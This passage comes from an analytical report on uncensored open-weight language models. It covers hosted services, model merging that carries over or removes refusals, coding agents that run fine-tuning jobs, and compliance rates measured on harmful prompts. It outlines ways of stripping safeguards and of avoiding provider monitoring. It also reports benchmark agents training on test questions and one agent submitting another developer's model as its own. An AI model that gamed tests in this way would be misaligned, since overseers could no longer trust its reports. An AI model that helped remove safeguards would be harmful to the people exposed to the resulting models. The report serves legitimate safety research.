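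But builders had many chances to come across Dolphin even without the registry, because its creator has published 1,566 repositories on Hugging Face. A count of applications also gives an abandoned weekend project the same weight as a popular program. The applications built on huihui-ai's models have 4,264 stars in total, more than a third of the stars for all 1,643 applications, so they may well reach more people than those built on Dolphin.

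The timing is weaker evidence for Ollama than against Heretic. 10a Labs does not say what it means by the registry maturing or when that happened, so almost any change in 2025 would fit. Lin and colleagues' monthly counts also show that the supply of uncensored models was growing long before Heretic, and builders may have responded to that growth some months later. The models were improving too, and a growing share of the uncensored ones came from Qwen. A builder who had found earlier small models too weak to be useful might have tried again with these.

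10a Labs also has no baseline for GitHub as a whole. If applications built on ordinary language models grew fivefold over the same period, the increase needs no explanation specific to uncensored models. That is quite possible, since AI assistants were making all kinds of software easier to write. A proper test would compare the two groups month by month. It would also check whether applications using an uncensored model became more common after the model entered Ollama's registry, compared with similar models that were not added. The test would be worth doing because changing one program's registry is easier than changing what a thousand producers do.

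The application counts also don't show whether Heretic had an effect later on. 10a Labs's monthly figures for applications end in late 2025, and builders would have needed time to adopt models made with Heretic.

### Hosted services

A hosted service runs the model on a company's machines, and the customer reaches it through a website or from another program. The customer doesn't need to know about memory, file formats or registries, or even which model they are using. Lin and colleagues found that Muah.AI, a role-play site, had relabelled two uncensored models "LLMv1" and "LLMv2", apparently to hide where they came from.

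Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model on OpenRouter, but that marketplace mainly serves programmers, and Lin and colleagues had already found many more on websites for the general public. They collected 188 sites that seemed to offer uncensored text and identified the models behind 65 of them. Of these 65, 52 used at least one uncensored open-weight model. Fifteen of the 52 were free, 19 charged a subscription and 18 sold credits. Most of them offered a choice of models, and 71% included at least one that was closed or still had its safeguards.

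Venice.ai is a larger company that sells access to 144 models for text, images, video and sound. These include mainstream models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so most customers could use the service without using an uncensored model. According to 10a Labs, Venice.ai also paid the creator of Dolphin to make an uncensored version of a Mistral model, and it offers another model that somebody altered with Heretic. Its standard uncensored model costs $0.20 per million tokens (word fragments) that a customer sends, or roughly 750,000 English words. For light use, this is much cheaper than buying a better computer.

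In September 2026, Abliteration, a small company in Palo Alto, began selling access to a more capable model. Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* reports that the company took GLM-5.3, which the Chinese developer Z.ai had released the month before, and removed the mechanisms that made it refuse requests. Abliteration advertises the result as AI that "doesn't say no" and markets it for simulating attacks on computer systems and testing AI agents. Customers can use the model in a web browser, according to SC Media, so they need about as much skill as users of any other chatbot.

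The company says the model's reasoning and coding abilities carried over unchanged, but the coverage includes no independent test of this and no customer numbers. The launch is evidence that people without technical skill can buy access to a strong model with few safeguards, but it doesn't show whether many of them do.

Gizmodo quotes an investor and podcast host, Ejaaz Amahadeen, who called the launch a "nightmare scenario" and expected it to create a grey market in models without safeguards. Venice.ai and the 52 websites suggest that such a market already existed, but the models on offer had improved. Earlier services mostly ran small or ageing models, and the model most often used on the 52 websites had 13 billion parameters. Abliteration altered and hosted a leading open-weight model within weeks of its release.

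A company that hosts a model also keeps some of the control that a developer loses by publishing weights. Abliteration can see what its customers ask, close their accounts and block subjects in a way that customers cannot undo. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that the company's models will not write text describing child sexual abuse or self-harm. SC Media, summarising a report by TechCrunch, adds that the company offers customers an optional moderation layer and is working on ways to prevent violence. It has not yet introduced robust identity checks, so it has little means of telling a security tester from someone who claims to be one. Even without such checks, a cautious criminal might still prefer a weaker model at home to a stronger hosted one, because the host may keep a record.

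If Venice.ai closed, its commissioned model would still be available on Hugging Face, where 10a Labs counted 73 repackaged copies made by mradermacher, Triangle104 and others. Abliteration does not offer its altered version of GLM-5.3 for download, according to *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026). Its customers would lose access to an altered GLM-5.3 as soon as the service shut down, unless another producer had published one.

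## Model merging and inherited loss of safeguards

Anyone who downloads an uncensored model can use it to make another one. The easiest way is model merging, which combines the weights of two or more models without ordinary training. Hobbyists merge models to get, say, the prose style of one and the reasoning of another. If one of the original models has lost its safeguards, the merged model may lack them too, and so may any model built on it.

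### How merging works

Two models of the same design have the same number of weights in the same arrangement, so each weight in one has a counterpart in the other. The simplest merge takes a weighted average of each pair:

merged weight = α × weight in model A + (1 − α) × weight in model B

The person making the merge chooses α, a number between 0 and 1 that sets model A's share of the average. If a weight is 0.42 in model A and 0.30 in model B, an equal merge (α = 0.5) gives 0.36, while α = 0.75 gives 0.39. A program repeats this for each of the billions of weights.

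Averaging two models' weights works only if the paired weights do similar jobs. Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues explain in *Arcee's MergeKit* (2024) that the parent models must therefore share an architecture and starting weights, which usually means they were fine-tuned from the same base model. Two networks trained separately from random starting weights can learn the same skill but store it in different places, so averaging them blends unrelated numbers. Researchers have methods for rearranging one network to match another, but few people use them.

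This limits how far missing safeguards can spread. People can merge an uncensored Llama model with its close relatives, but they can't average it with a Qwen or Gemma model. When a developer releases an entirely new model, somebody usually has to remove its safeguards by another method before anyone can spread the change by merging.

Other methods work with the changes that fine-tuning made. Subtracting the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's weights gives a list of these changes, called a task vector. Task arithmetic adds several task vectors to the base:

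merged weight = base weight + λ₁ × change in model 1 + λ₂ × change in model 2

The multipliers λ₁ and λ₂ scale the two sets of changes. TIES, a refinement, discards the smallest changes and, where two models' changes to a weight have opposite signs, keeps only the prevailing direction. DARE drops changes at random and enlarges the rest to compensate. Spherical linear interpolation (SLERP) follows a curve between two models instead of a straight line, though *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) notes that models with a common base are so alike that the curve and the line nearly coincide. Passthrough merging stacks layers from several models into a larger one without averaging them.

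People can also subtract a task vector. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that subtracting the changes made by safety training can recover a model without safeguards. Merging would then be a way to remove safeguards as well as to pass on their absence. But whoever does this must first isolate those changes, and the survey reports that aggressive subtraction to remove bias often makes a model less fluent and less capable.

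### Why merging takes little skill

Unlike fine-tuning, an ordinary merge requires no examples and no training run. MergeKit, a free toolkit by Goddard and colleagues, works from a short text file that names the parent models, the method and the proportions. Its developers say that users need no coding experience and can share and adapt each other's files, called recipes. The program loads only the parts of each model it needs at a given moment, so it can run on a laptop with little memory and no graphics card. A browser version on Hugging Face offers ready-made recipes and uploads the finished model.

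These are the developers' claims about their own product, but many people have used it. Lin and colleagues identified 744 uncensored models made by merging. The descriptions of 538 (72%) named MergeKit, and another 42 named LazyMergeKit, which is derived from it.

A good merge still takes some judgement or luck. Goddard and colleagues merged a medical model with Meta's Llama 2 chat model in four ways and tested the results on multiple-choice medical questions. The two original models scored 24.1% and 35.5%. The SLERP merge scored 36.9%, but a merge that combined DARE and TIES scored only 27.6%. A beginner could not have predicted this, but merging takes little enough compute that they could try several methods and keep the best, provided they had some way to tell which was best.

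Most people who merge uncensored models also depend on a producer who has already removed the refusals. Merging therefore lets many more people publish new uncensored models without adding much to the number who can remove safeguards themselves.

### How common merged models are

In mid-2025, Lin and colleagues' collection included 744 models made by merging and 548 made by abliteration. They found 14 merging methods in use, with SLERP the most common. One of the more elaborate merges combined six models, two of them uncensored, in three stages to produce a model for role-play and storytelling.

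10a Labs found 547 merges among its 12,360 repositories, or 4.4%, and most of them involved Llama or Mistral models. This share is lower than Lin and colleagues' figure, but their collection also covers earlier years and uses a wider definition, so the difference does not show that merging declined. Without compressed copies, merges make up about a quarter of Lin and colleagues' models and 13% of 10a Labs' repositories.

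Both counts probably understate how many models descend from a merge. The totals usually list a redistributor's compressed copy of a merged model as a compressed copy, and may list a model fine-tuned from a merge as a fine-tuned model.

### How merged models behave

Lin and colleagues tested 12 of the merged models with 55 harmful prompts each. The models answered 65.82% of the prompts without a stock refusal phrase, compared with 62.46% for their parents. The parents already complied most of the time, whereas the fine-tuned and abliterated models in the same study came from models that mostly refused. The 3.4 percentage point gap is about 22 answers out of 660, too few to show that merging itself makes models more compliant.

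The researchers conclude that merged models balance the behaviour of their parents, and give Konstanta-7B as an example. One of its parents answered 47 of the 55 prompts (85.45%) and the other answered 26 (47.27%). Konstanta-7B answered 32 (58.18%), which is between the two but below their midpoint of 66.36%. Compliance therefore did not simply average, unless the model's creator gave the more cautious parent about 71% of the weight. The difference from the midpoint is only four or five prompts, so it could also be chance.

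Harmfulness ratings show a different pattern from the refusal count. On a scale of 1 to 5, GPT-4o gave the parents' answers averages of 4.69 and 3.83. Konstanta-7B averaged 4.65, almost the same as the more harmful parent, and a second AI judge gave it the same score. If these averages cover all 55 answers, the refusal count overstates how often the model refused. Even if all 32 compliant answers had scored 5 and the 23 apparent refusals had scored 1, the average would have been only 3.3. Many of the answers that contained a refusal phrase must then have been harmful, perhaps because the model apologised and then helped anyway. A merged model may therefore still use refusal phrases in answers that provide harmful help.

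### Inheritance by people who did not seek it

The safeguarded models in the study answered an average of 23% of harmful prompts, and the more cautious parent of Konstanta-7B answered twice that share. Someone who chose this parent as the safer model for a merge would already have been using one with weak safeguards.

Users of later merges have even less reason to suspect a problem. Lin and colleagues describe Cognitron-8B, a merge of two uncensored models and one built for reasoning. Another hobbyist might choose it for its reasoning, merge it with a model that writes good stories, and publish the result as a writing assistant. A teacher who downloaded that assistant to produce class exercises would get a model with weakened refusals without seeking one, and a redistributor who compressed the assistant would pass on the weakened refusals.

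Each equal merge with a safeguarded model halves the uncensored ancestor's share of the weights, so after three such merges the ancestor contributes an eighth. Its effect on behaviour may fade faster or more slowly than its share. Nobody has measured how often people unknowingly acquire uncensored models through merges. The role-play and "uncensored" labels on many merges suggest that many users choose them knowingly.

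### Whether one parent spoils a merge

According to *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026), a 2024 paper by Hammoud and colleagues, subtitled "One bad model spoils the bunch", showed that merging a misaligned model (here, one with unsafe behaviour) with aligned ones can compromise safety. Choudhary and colleagues found in their own experiment that this does not always happen.

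The researchers fine-tuned two versions of Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model. They trained one to refuse harmful jailbreak prompts and the other to rate the harmfulness of medical prompts on a four-level scale. The second version refused only 0.8% of the jailbreaks, probably because it had learned to rate prompts instead of declining them. The researchers then merged the two versions in equal parts, using each of four methods. They repeated the experiment with a refusal-trained version that had seen far fewer examples.

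| Share of jailbreaks refused | 262,000 refusal examples | 9,000 refusal examples |
|---|---|---|
| Parent trained to refuse | 88.0% | 77.0% |
| Parent trained to rate harm | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Midpoint of the parents | 44.4% | 38.9% |
| Plain average of the weights | 81.1% | 58.8% |
| SLERP | 81.2% | 58.8% |
| TIES | 82.2% | 69.2% |
| DARE with TIES | 85.3% | 29.2% |

In the first experiment, every merge refused nearly as often as the parent trained to refuse, even though the other parent hardly ever refused. Refusal training had altered each layer four to five times as much as the other training, which Choudhary and colleagues say is why it dominated the merge. The two sets of changes pointed in almost unrelated directions and did not cancel each other out.

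When the researchers cut the number of refusal examples, the merged models refused less often, and the refusal rate depended heavily on the merging method. Merging the same two parents with TIES produced a model that refused 69% of the jailbreaks, while DARE with TIES produced one that refused 29%. These results support the explanation but don't prove it, because the parent trained on fewer examples was also weaker at refusing on its own.

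If the explanation also holds for uncensored parents, a heavily retrained parent would affect a merge more than a lightly edited one. This is still a guess, because the experiment used one small model and one pair of parents, and nobody had deliberately removed the safeguards from either parent.

*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) comes closer to the case of a parent without safeguards by merging two instruction-tuned models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, with their own base models in a range of proportions. As the share of the base model rose, the merged models lost some of their restraint, with scores on a test of toxic writing worsening until they levelled off near the base model's own. They did not gain hazardous knowledge, as scores on a test of it barely moved, staying between 60% and 62% for Qwen.

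The researchers argue that such merges add no new risk, because anyone can already download the base model and a merge is at least as safe. Their reasoning is incomplete, because a merge that still follows instructions well but refuses less could be more useful for misuse than the base model, which is not an assistant. The toxicity test also does not measure whether a model will explain how to make a weapon.

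### Merging that preserves safeguards

Merging can also protect or restore safeguards. Fine-tuning on harmless material can weaken a model's refusals. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) reports that merging a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning reduces this damage while improving performance on the new task. The method needs no additional safety examples, which matters because developers rarely release the high-quality examples they use.

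*Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2025) applied a similar idea to Llama 3 models specialised in medicine and finance, merging in the changes that had made another model safe. The specialised models became substantially safer and lost little or no performance on tests in their own fields.

Some newer methods choose more carefully what to merge. The survey describes SafeMERGE as selecting individual layers. LED-Merging looks for neurons where the parents' changes conflict and keeps those changes apart. *AlignMerge* (2025) adds constraints meant to keep the merged model close to a parent known to be safe. In its examples, ordinary merging sometimes produced borderline answers that toxicity filters would have let through. The constrained merges stayed close to the safe parent without copying its blanket refusals to discuss subjects such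 as protest.

All of these methods work only if the person doing the merging chooses to use them. They could help a hospital that wants a medical model to keep its refusals, or a hobbyist who has unknowingly picked an uncensored parent model. Someone who wants a model without refusals can use a different merging method. A toolkit could still reduce accidental loss by making a protective method its default.

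### Incomplete family records

Users could avoid inherited problems by checking a model's ancestors if the records were complete. Hugging Face gives uploaders a field for naming the parent model, but Bin Adil and Aamir note that the field is optional and nobody verifies the entries. They cite a study by Horwitz and colleagues that found that more than 60% of models on the site name no parent, though some of these may be original models that have none.

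*Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) found that some uploaders name a model's parent only in its description and others only in a configuration file, so checking one place can miss it. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (2026) had to combine several kinds of record to build a family tree of models published up to February 2026, because no single kind was complete.

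10a Labs could not identify the original developer's model behind 777 of its repositories (6.3%), mostly repackaged copies with invented names. That is far below 60%, but the task was easier, because a model's name or description often shows that it belongs to the Llama family. Tracing a merge requires finding every parent, and then every parent's parents. If each model in a line had a 40% chance of having its parent listed, independently of the others, a record going back three generations would be complete only 6% of the time.

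Bin Adil and Aamir's program, modelDNA, looks for ancestry in the weights themselves. It samples the same positions in every model, which for a typical model with 7 billion weights means reading 100 to 300 megabytes instead of about 15 gigabytes. Because most merges are close to weighted averages, the sampled weights should follow the same formula:

sample from the merge ≈ α₁ × sample from parent 1 + α₂ × sample from parent 2 + …

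The program finds the best-fitting proportions that add up to 1. For one merge whose maker had published proportions of 36%, 34% and 30%, it recovered 37.1%, 34.7% and 29.1%. It still did not certify the model as a merge, because two of the parents were too similar and the merging method had added too much noise.

The program needs a list of possible parents. When Bin Adil and Aamir gave it the true parent of a model called AlphaMonarch-7B, it gave that parent 100% of the credit. When they supplied only more distant ancestors, it divided the credit among them and gave one grandparent 44%. Its built-in collection covers 37 foundation models, so an investigator has to suspect a particular uncensored ancestor and add it to the list. The first scan also flags a merge only when the parents come from different families, so it misses most merges made by averaging. Someone who wants to hide a model's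 origin can also rearrange its weights to defeat most of the comparisons.

A merged model must be tested to find out whether it refuses harmful requests, because even a complete record of its ancestry does not show this. In Choudhary and colleagues' second experiment, one merged model refused more than twice as often as another made from the same parents.

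## AI coding assistants and agents that run fine-tuning jobs

Merging and abliteration do not require a training run. Fine-tuning is harder for a beginner, who has to prepare examples, get a training program to work and work out why it crashes. AI systems can now do much of this. Researchers have measured how well these systems train models for ordinary purposes such as maths and coding, but there is very little evidence of how much they help a beginner remove safeguards.

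### Three kinds of help

An AI system can explain how fine-tuning works, write the code for it, or run the whole job. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes a similar progression in how the company's staff used AI. They began by copying short pieces of code from chatbots into their editors. Later systems edited whole files. Current ones, called coding agents, write code, run it, read the errors and try again.

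| Kind of help | Knowledge it can replace | What the user still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining | Finding and understanding a guide | Adapt the code, run it and describe any errors |
| Writing code | Programming | Run the code on a suitable machine and report what happened |
| Running the job | Choosing settings and fixing errors | Say what the model should do and judge whether it does |

An agent lowers the skill barrier the most because it takes over the trial and error, which is hard to learn from a guide. It can also test the finished model, but someone has to choose a test that a bad model would fail.

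### Fine-tuning by conversation

Hugging Face's *We Got Claude to Fine-Tune an Open Source LLM* (2025) is a tutorial for an add-on for coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The user names a model and a dataset in plain English. The agent checks the dataset's format, which Hugging Face calls the most common source of failed training, then picks a graphics card to rent, estimates the cost and asks for approval. It submits the job to Hugging Face's machines, reports on progress, suggests fixes for problems and can convert the trained model to run on a home computer. In the worked example, training a model with 0.6 billion weights takes about 20 minutes and costs about 30 cents.

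Hugging Face concludes in its tutorial that people can now do through conversation what used to take a specialised skill. But the company is promoting its own service and doesn't report how often the jobs succeed. It also gives incompatible size limits, first saying that the service can train models of up to 70 billion weights and later that it is unsuitable for models of 7 billion or more. The lower limit would exclude the most common size of uncensored model, about 8 billion weights.

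The user must still install a coding agent, connect it to a Hugging Face account and choose the dataset. By May 2026, Anthropic's plugin directory for Claude Code listed 34,575 installs of the Hugging Face Skills add-on. That is Anthropic's own count, and many of the people who installed the add-on may never have trained anything, since it also searches for models and manages files.

### How well agents train models

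The most detailed independent evidence comes from *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built mainly by researchers in Tübingen, Germany. It gave each agent a small base model, a test on which to improve it, internet access and ten hours on one powerful graphics card, but no training code, examples or settings. The benchmark paired four base models of 1.7 to 4 billion weights with seven tests, making 28 combinations. Agents could train in any way they liked, but they could not train on the test questions or submit a different model.

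The overall score is a weighted average, which gives more weight to tests on which the developers' own training had achieved smaller gains:

weight of a test ∝ 1 ÷ (score of official models − score of base models)

A point on the competition maths test therefore counts about three times as much as a point on function calling (issuing correctly formatted commands to other software). The official models are the assistants that developers made from the same base models.

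| | Overall | Function calling | School maths | Competition maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official models | 51.1% | 85.0% | 87.0% | 29.2% |
| Trained by Claude Opus 4.6, the best agent | 23.2% | 75.9% | 41.0% | 5.0% |
| Base models shown worked examples | 18.1% | 1.7% | 45.0% | 5.1% |
| Base models without examples | 7.5% | 1.5% | 20.4% | 1.7% |

By training the base models, Claude Opus 4.6 tripled their score, but this was still less than half the official models' score. The tripling overstates what the training added, because base models often produce a correct answer in the wrong form. A few worked examples in the prompt raise their score to 18.1% without any training. The models Opus 4.6 trained scored only 5.1 points higher than that, and function calling accounts for the whole lead.

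Function calling and refusals both depend more on how a model responds than on what it knows, so agents may be better at removing refusals than their overall score suggests. This is only an analogy, because the benchmark doesn't test refusals and its base models had no refusal training to undo.

On some narrow tasks, models trained by agents outscored the developers' own versions. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma 3 4B to score 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's official version. The comparison favours the agent because Google was training a model for many uses. In several other runs, the same agent trained on the test questions. Rank and colleagues used an AI judge to catch such cheating but acknowledge that it may have missed some cases.

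Claude Opus 4.5 recovered from two errors in a run where it had to train Gemma 3 4B to write Python. Its first attempt used 203,178 examples and ran out of time after nearly six hours, 38% of the way through. The agent cut the examples to 20,000 and finished. The trained model then failed to load because of a missing file, which the agent identified and downloaded. The model's score rose from 0% to 28.7%, and further training took it to 37.3%. The run lasted 9 hours and 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in fees for Claude, plus graphics card rental. A beginner working from a guide might well have given up at either error.

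Newer agents do better. *TrainExplorer* (November 2026) reports results for several of the benchmark's base models. One of them, Qwen3-4B-Base, scored 36.5% when trained by Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.8% when trained by Claude Code running Opus 4.8, compared with 44.8% for Alibaba's official version. These scores are not comparable with the earlier 23.2%, because Qwen3-4B-Base is much stronger than the benchmark's other three base models. It scores about 29% with worked examples alone, based on Rank and colleagues' results and the benchmark's weighting. GPT-5.6 Sol clearly improved on that score, but Opus 4.8 barely did.

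### Failures that a beginner might miss

Some agents never produced a working model. Many runs with Alibaba's Qwen3 Max ended within three hours without usable weights. Results also varied widely between attempts. GPT-5.2 averaged 52.5% on function calling with a standard deviation of 40.8 points, so some attempts went very well and others failed almost completely. A beginner whose first attempt failed would not know that a second might work.

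Other runs only appeared to succeed. In a later batch, the judge flagged five agents a total of 23 times for training on test material. Claude Opus 4.6, the best performer, received 12 of those flags in 84 runs. After several failed attempts at training, the agent running Kimi K2.5 submitted Alibaba's official model instead of its own.

An agent removing refusals could similarly report that a model now answers everything when the test was too easy or the answers are nonsense. An experienced producer would notice this by reading some of the answers, but a beginner might accept the agent's report. The benchmark does not measure how often this would happen, but it shows that agents sometimes present a bad result as a good one even when told the rules.

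### Faster training code at Anthropic

Anthropic reports much larger gains on a related task. The company asks each new model it releases to speed up code that trains a small AI model as much as possible, while still passing the original correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

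All these figures are self-reported. Anthropic itself warns against reading them as real-world training speed-ups, because the multiple depends on how much the original code could be improved. Comparing the models with each other and with the human is more informative.

The results show that agents have become far better at changing code, running it and measuring the effect. The results are weaker evidence about the skill barrier, because the task starts from a working program and comes with a fixed goal and an automatic check. Beginners also don't need more speed, since small fine-tuning jobs already finish in minutes.

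Agents still seem weaker at deciding what to try next. Anthropic looked at 129 moments in its own research sessions when a person had chosen a poor next step, and asked its models for a better one. A Claude judge preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time. At another 127 moments, when the person's choice had been good, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. But these people were Anthropic researchers, and a beginner would probably choose worse than either the researchers or the models.

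### Novices with AI help

No known controlled trial compares novices removing safeguards with and without an AI assistant. The nearest evidence concerns hacking. In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues studied low-skilled attackers, known as script kiddies, who stand to gain most from AI-written code. They built eight simple attack tasks and divided each into expert-checked steps. Thirty-eight novices made 101 attempts, some with code from mid-2025 language models and others with only the internet.

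The novices with AI code got 0.88 steps further on average (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71) and completed more steps in seven of the eight tasks. A second analysis, which combined the effects of the separate tasks, was inconclusive. It estimated a 59% chance that a random person with AI code would do better than a random person without it, but the interval of 46% to 72% included 50%, which would mean no difference.

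The study also tested ten models on harmful goals split into harmless-looking steps. The models rarely refused, even though they identified the danger in a separate evaluation.

Weaker participants benefited most from the AI code, closing an average of 47% of the gap to the best performers. Some of this could be chance, because people who do unusually badly once tend to do better the next time. Many members of the cybercrime forums that Hughes and colleagues studied argued instead that coding assistants mainly help people who are already proficient. Both could be true if novices get further than before but seldom finish.

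Two differences should make AI help more effective for fine-tuning than for the hacking tasks. An attack has to work against a particular target, while fine-tuning runs on the user's own or rented machine with software made for the purpose. The steps of a fine-tuning job are also routine, so a model should be less likely to refuse them. However, a training run can finish without an error message and still produce a bad model. The novices in the study also worked from steps that experts had checked, and they received code rather than an agent that could run it.

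RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* suggests that using an agent makes a large difference. People without a cybersecurity background had failed a set of hacking challenges even with eight hours and chatbot access to August 2025 models. RAND says such users can now solve all of them in under an hour if they can install Claude Code. The models improved over the same period, so it is unclear how much of the change came from using an agent. RAND concedes that some non-technical users may find the installation daunting.

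*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports a trial in which novices with language models were about four times as accurate as novices without them. But the models often did better alone than when a novice directed them. If that also holds for fine-tuning, a beginner would gain more from an agent that needs few instructions than from a chatbot that helps only when the user knows what to ask.

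### When an agent adds something

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that researchers should measure how much a model adds to a person's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow. For removing safeguards, those tools include one-command removal programs, written guides and uncensored models that anyone can download. An agent that enabled every beginner to produce uncensored models competently might still change little if beginners could already download the models they wanted.

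If nobody has published an uncensored copy of a model, every beginner whom the agent helps to make one gains access to it. As in the earlier invented example, when more people make their own copies, it is also more likely that one of them will publish a copy for everyone else.

Uncensored copies of popular small models appear within days of release. Kimi K2.5 broke the benchmark's rules by submitting a finished model, but using one would be sensible for a person who just wants a model that works. An agent could still help that person choose a file that fits their computer and install the program to run it. This may not widen access much, since anyone who can install a coding agent can probably install Ollama too.

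An agent could matter more for a model that nobody has altered, perhaps because it is obscure or because its design is too new for the existing removal programs. The agent could use an existing method, supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers. Producers were removing refusals this way before abliteration existed, and every agent in Rank and colleagues' study relied mainly on it. But the agents rarely tried anything other than adjusting their data and settings and training again, which might not help with a model that standard training software cannot load.

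The evidence is also thinnest for these cases, because the benchmark's four models all had 4 billion weights or fewer and came from well-known families with good software support. For the very largest models, the main obstacle is hardware, which an agent does not supply.

### Providers' rules, refusals and monitoring

A company that runs a coding agent on its own servers can forbid some uses, train the model to refuse them and watch for violations. Anthropic's consumer terms, quoted in *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026), forbid customers from building competing products and give training any AI model as an example. Read literally, this could cover most fine-tuning, but Anthropic's own directory offers the Hugging Face add-on, so the company evidently tolerates ordinary training. The clause is about competition and does not distinguish fine-tuning that removes safeguards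 from fine-tuning that preserves them.

In June 2026 Anthropic added technical limits to Claude Fable 5 on help with developing frontier models, such as work on pre-training systems, large-scale training infrastructure and chip design. Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic. At first the model would give less effective help without telling the user. After AI researchers protested, Anthropic made the limits visible and passed such requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. The limits target organisations that might build a rival to Claude, so a hobbyist who fine-tunes a small model on one graphics card falls outside their stated purpose.

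Refusals depend on the model detecting a harmful purpose. The same training code can serve harmful or legitimate purposes, so the model has to rely on the data or what the user says. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding requests at rates comparable to those of its other recent models. Anthropic was testing its own product, and an overall refusal rate does not show how the model responds to requests to remove another model's safeguards.

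Providers could block more requests, but this would also block legitimate users. Anthropic uses separate AI systems, called classifiers, to screen requests for misuse. *Redeploying Fable 5* explains that Anthropic deliberately sets them to stop some requests that are probably harmless, because classifiers also miss dangerous ones. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, evaluators found that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in a test of long assignments because science questions were flagged as cybersecurity or biology. A classifier for detecting safeguard removal would probably stop a lot of ordinary training and safety research.

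Monitoring also has drawbacks. Anthropic requires some data from Fable 5 to be retained, so the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluations rather than expose its private questions. Records may deter people from misuse if they expect the provider to identify them. If a provider detects misuse only afterwards, it can close the account, but the user may already have the altered weights.

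### Agents outside a provider's control

A coding agent is a language model plus a program that lets the model run commands. Both can run on the user's own machine, where no company can see the requests or cut off access, and the user can choose a model whose refusals have already been removed. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) predicts that people will share such models the way novice hackers share scripts, and that provider guardrails will therefore fail in the long term.

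The article also claims that smaller open models, especially in groups, are as good as the leading companies' models. Rank and colleagues' results contradict this for model training, although their open-weight agents worked alone. GLM 5 scored 13.9% and Kimi K2.5 scored 10.3%, well below Opus 4.6's 23.2%. Two others, GLM 4.7 and Kimi K2 Thinking, did no better than leaving the base models untrained. None of the four is small enough to run on an ordinary laptop.

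By November 2026, the gap between open-weight and closed models had narrowed. In *TrainExplorer*'s results for Qwen3-4B-Base, the open-weight Kimi K3 reached 30.3%, half a percentage point behind Opus 4.8. Kimi K3 ran inside Anthropic's Claude Code, so a user can keep that program and replace the model. But Kimi K3 is far too large for a home computer, so most people could use it only through a hosting company, which can set its own rules.

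Smaller models may catch up, because researchers are working on training models to run fine-tuning jobs. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes several systems that raise agents' scores by organising their work, for example into separate stages for planning, data preparation and testing. RSI-Dojo generates practice tasks so that a model can learn to run training jobs without such a system. If this works for open-weight models that fit on a home computer, beginners could get competent help with fine-tuning from an agent that no provider monitors.

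## How well ready-made uncensored models work

Most people who want an uncensored model can download a finished one, but they then depend on how well a stranger altered it. The model may answer every request but get the answers wrong, and the alteration may have made it worse than the original. There is good evidence that these models answer most harmful requests, but much weaker evidence about whether the answers are correct or how much the alteration damaged the models.

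### How often they answer

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* tested 20 altered models and five with their safeguards intact on 50 prompts. The altered models complied with 80.0% of the prompts on average and the others with 19.2%. An earlier preprint reported 74.1% and 18.8%, which support the same conclusion. Forty-seven of the prompts were plain requests with no jailbreak attempt. Sokhansanj avoided the best-known sets of harmful prompts in case producers had used them to train their models.

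In this test, partial answers count as compliance, the same as full ones, while error messages and nonsense count as refusals. GPT-5 classified the answers, and on a sample of 300 it agreed with Sokhansanj's own classifications 99.7% of the time. Llama 3.3 70B agreed only 68.3% of the time, so the choice of judge can affect the results more than most differences between models do.

The 80% average also covers different kinds of requests. Some prompts tested Chinese rules on deepfakes and social stability, and ordinary models often answered those too. For harmful requests, such as writing a phishing script, compliance rose from almost zero in ordinary models to more than 75% in altered ones. That increase is more relevant to crime than the overall average. Larger altered models did not comply more often than smaller ones.

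Lin and colleagues provide a better comparison because they tested altered models alongside the originals. They used 55 prompts covering 11 categories of harm, and GPT-4o assigned the harm ratings below on a scale of 1 to 5.

| How producers made the model | Answered without a refusal phrase: parent models | Altered models | Harm rating: parent models | Altered models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training or fine-tuning | 20.61% | 77.58% | 1.71 | 4.43 |
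| Abliteration | 12.51% | 68.03% | 1.52 | 4.32 |
| Compression | 71.90% | 68.11% | 4.47 | 4.39 |

Fine-tuning and abliteration each raised compliance by more than 55 percentage points. Compression left compliance near its starting level, because the models being compressed had already lost their safeguards or never had any.

As with the merged model Konstanta-7B, the harm ratings suggest that the phrase count understates compliance. Across all the uncensored models, 69.29% of answers contained no refusal phrase, but the average rating was 4.24. If a share s of the answers had scored the maximum of 5 and the rest had scored 1, the average would be:

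average rating = 5s + 1 × (1 − s) = 1 + 4s

To average 4.24, GPT-4o must therefore have rated at least 81% of the answers as at least somewhat harmful, including many that contained a refusal phrase. For the safeguarded models, the same calculation gives 23.5%, almost the same as the 23.12% from the phrase count.

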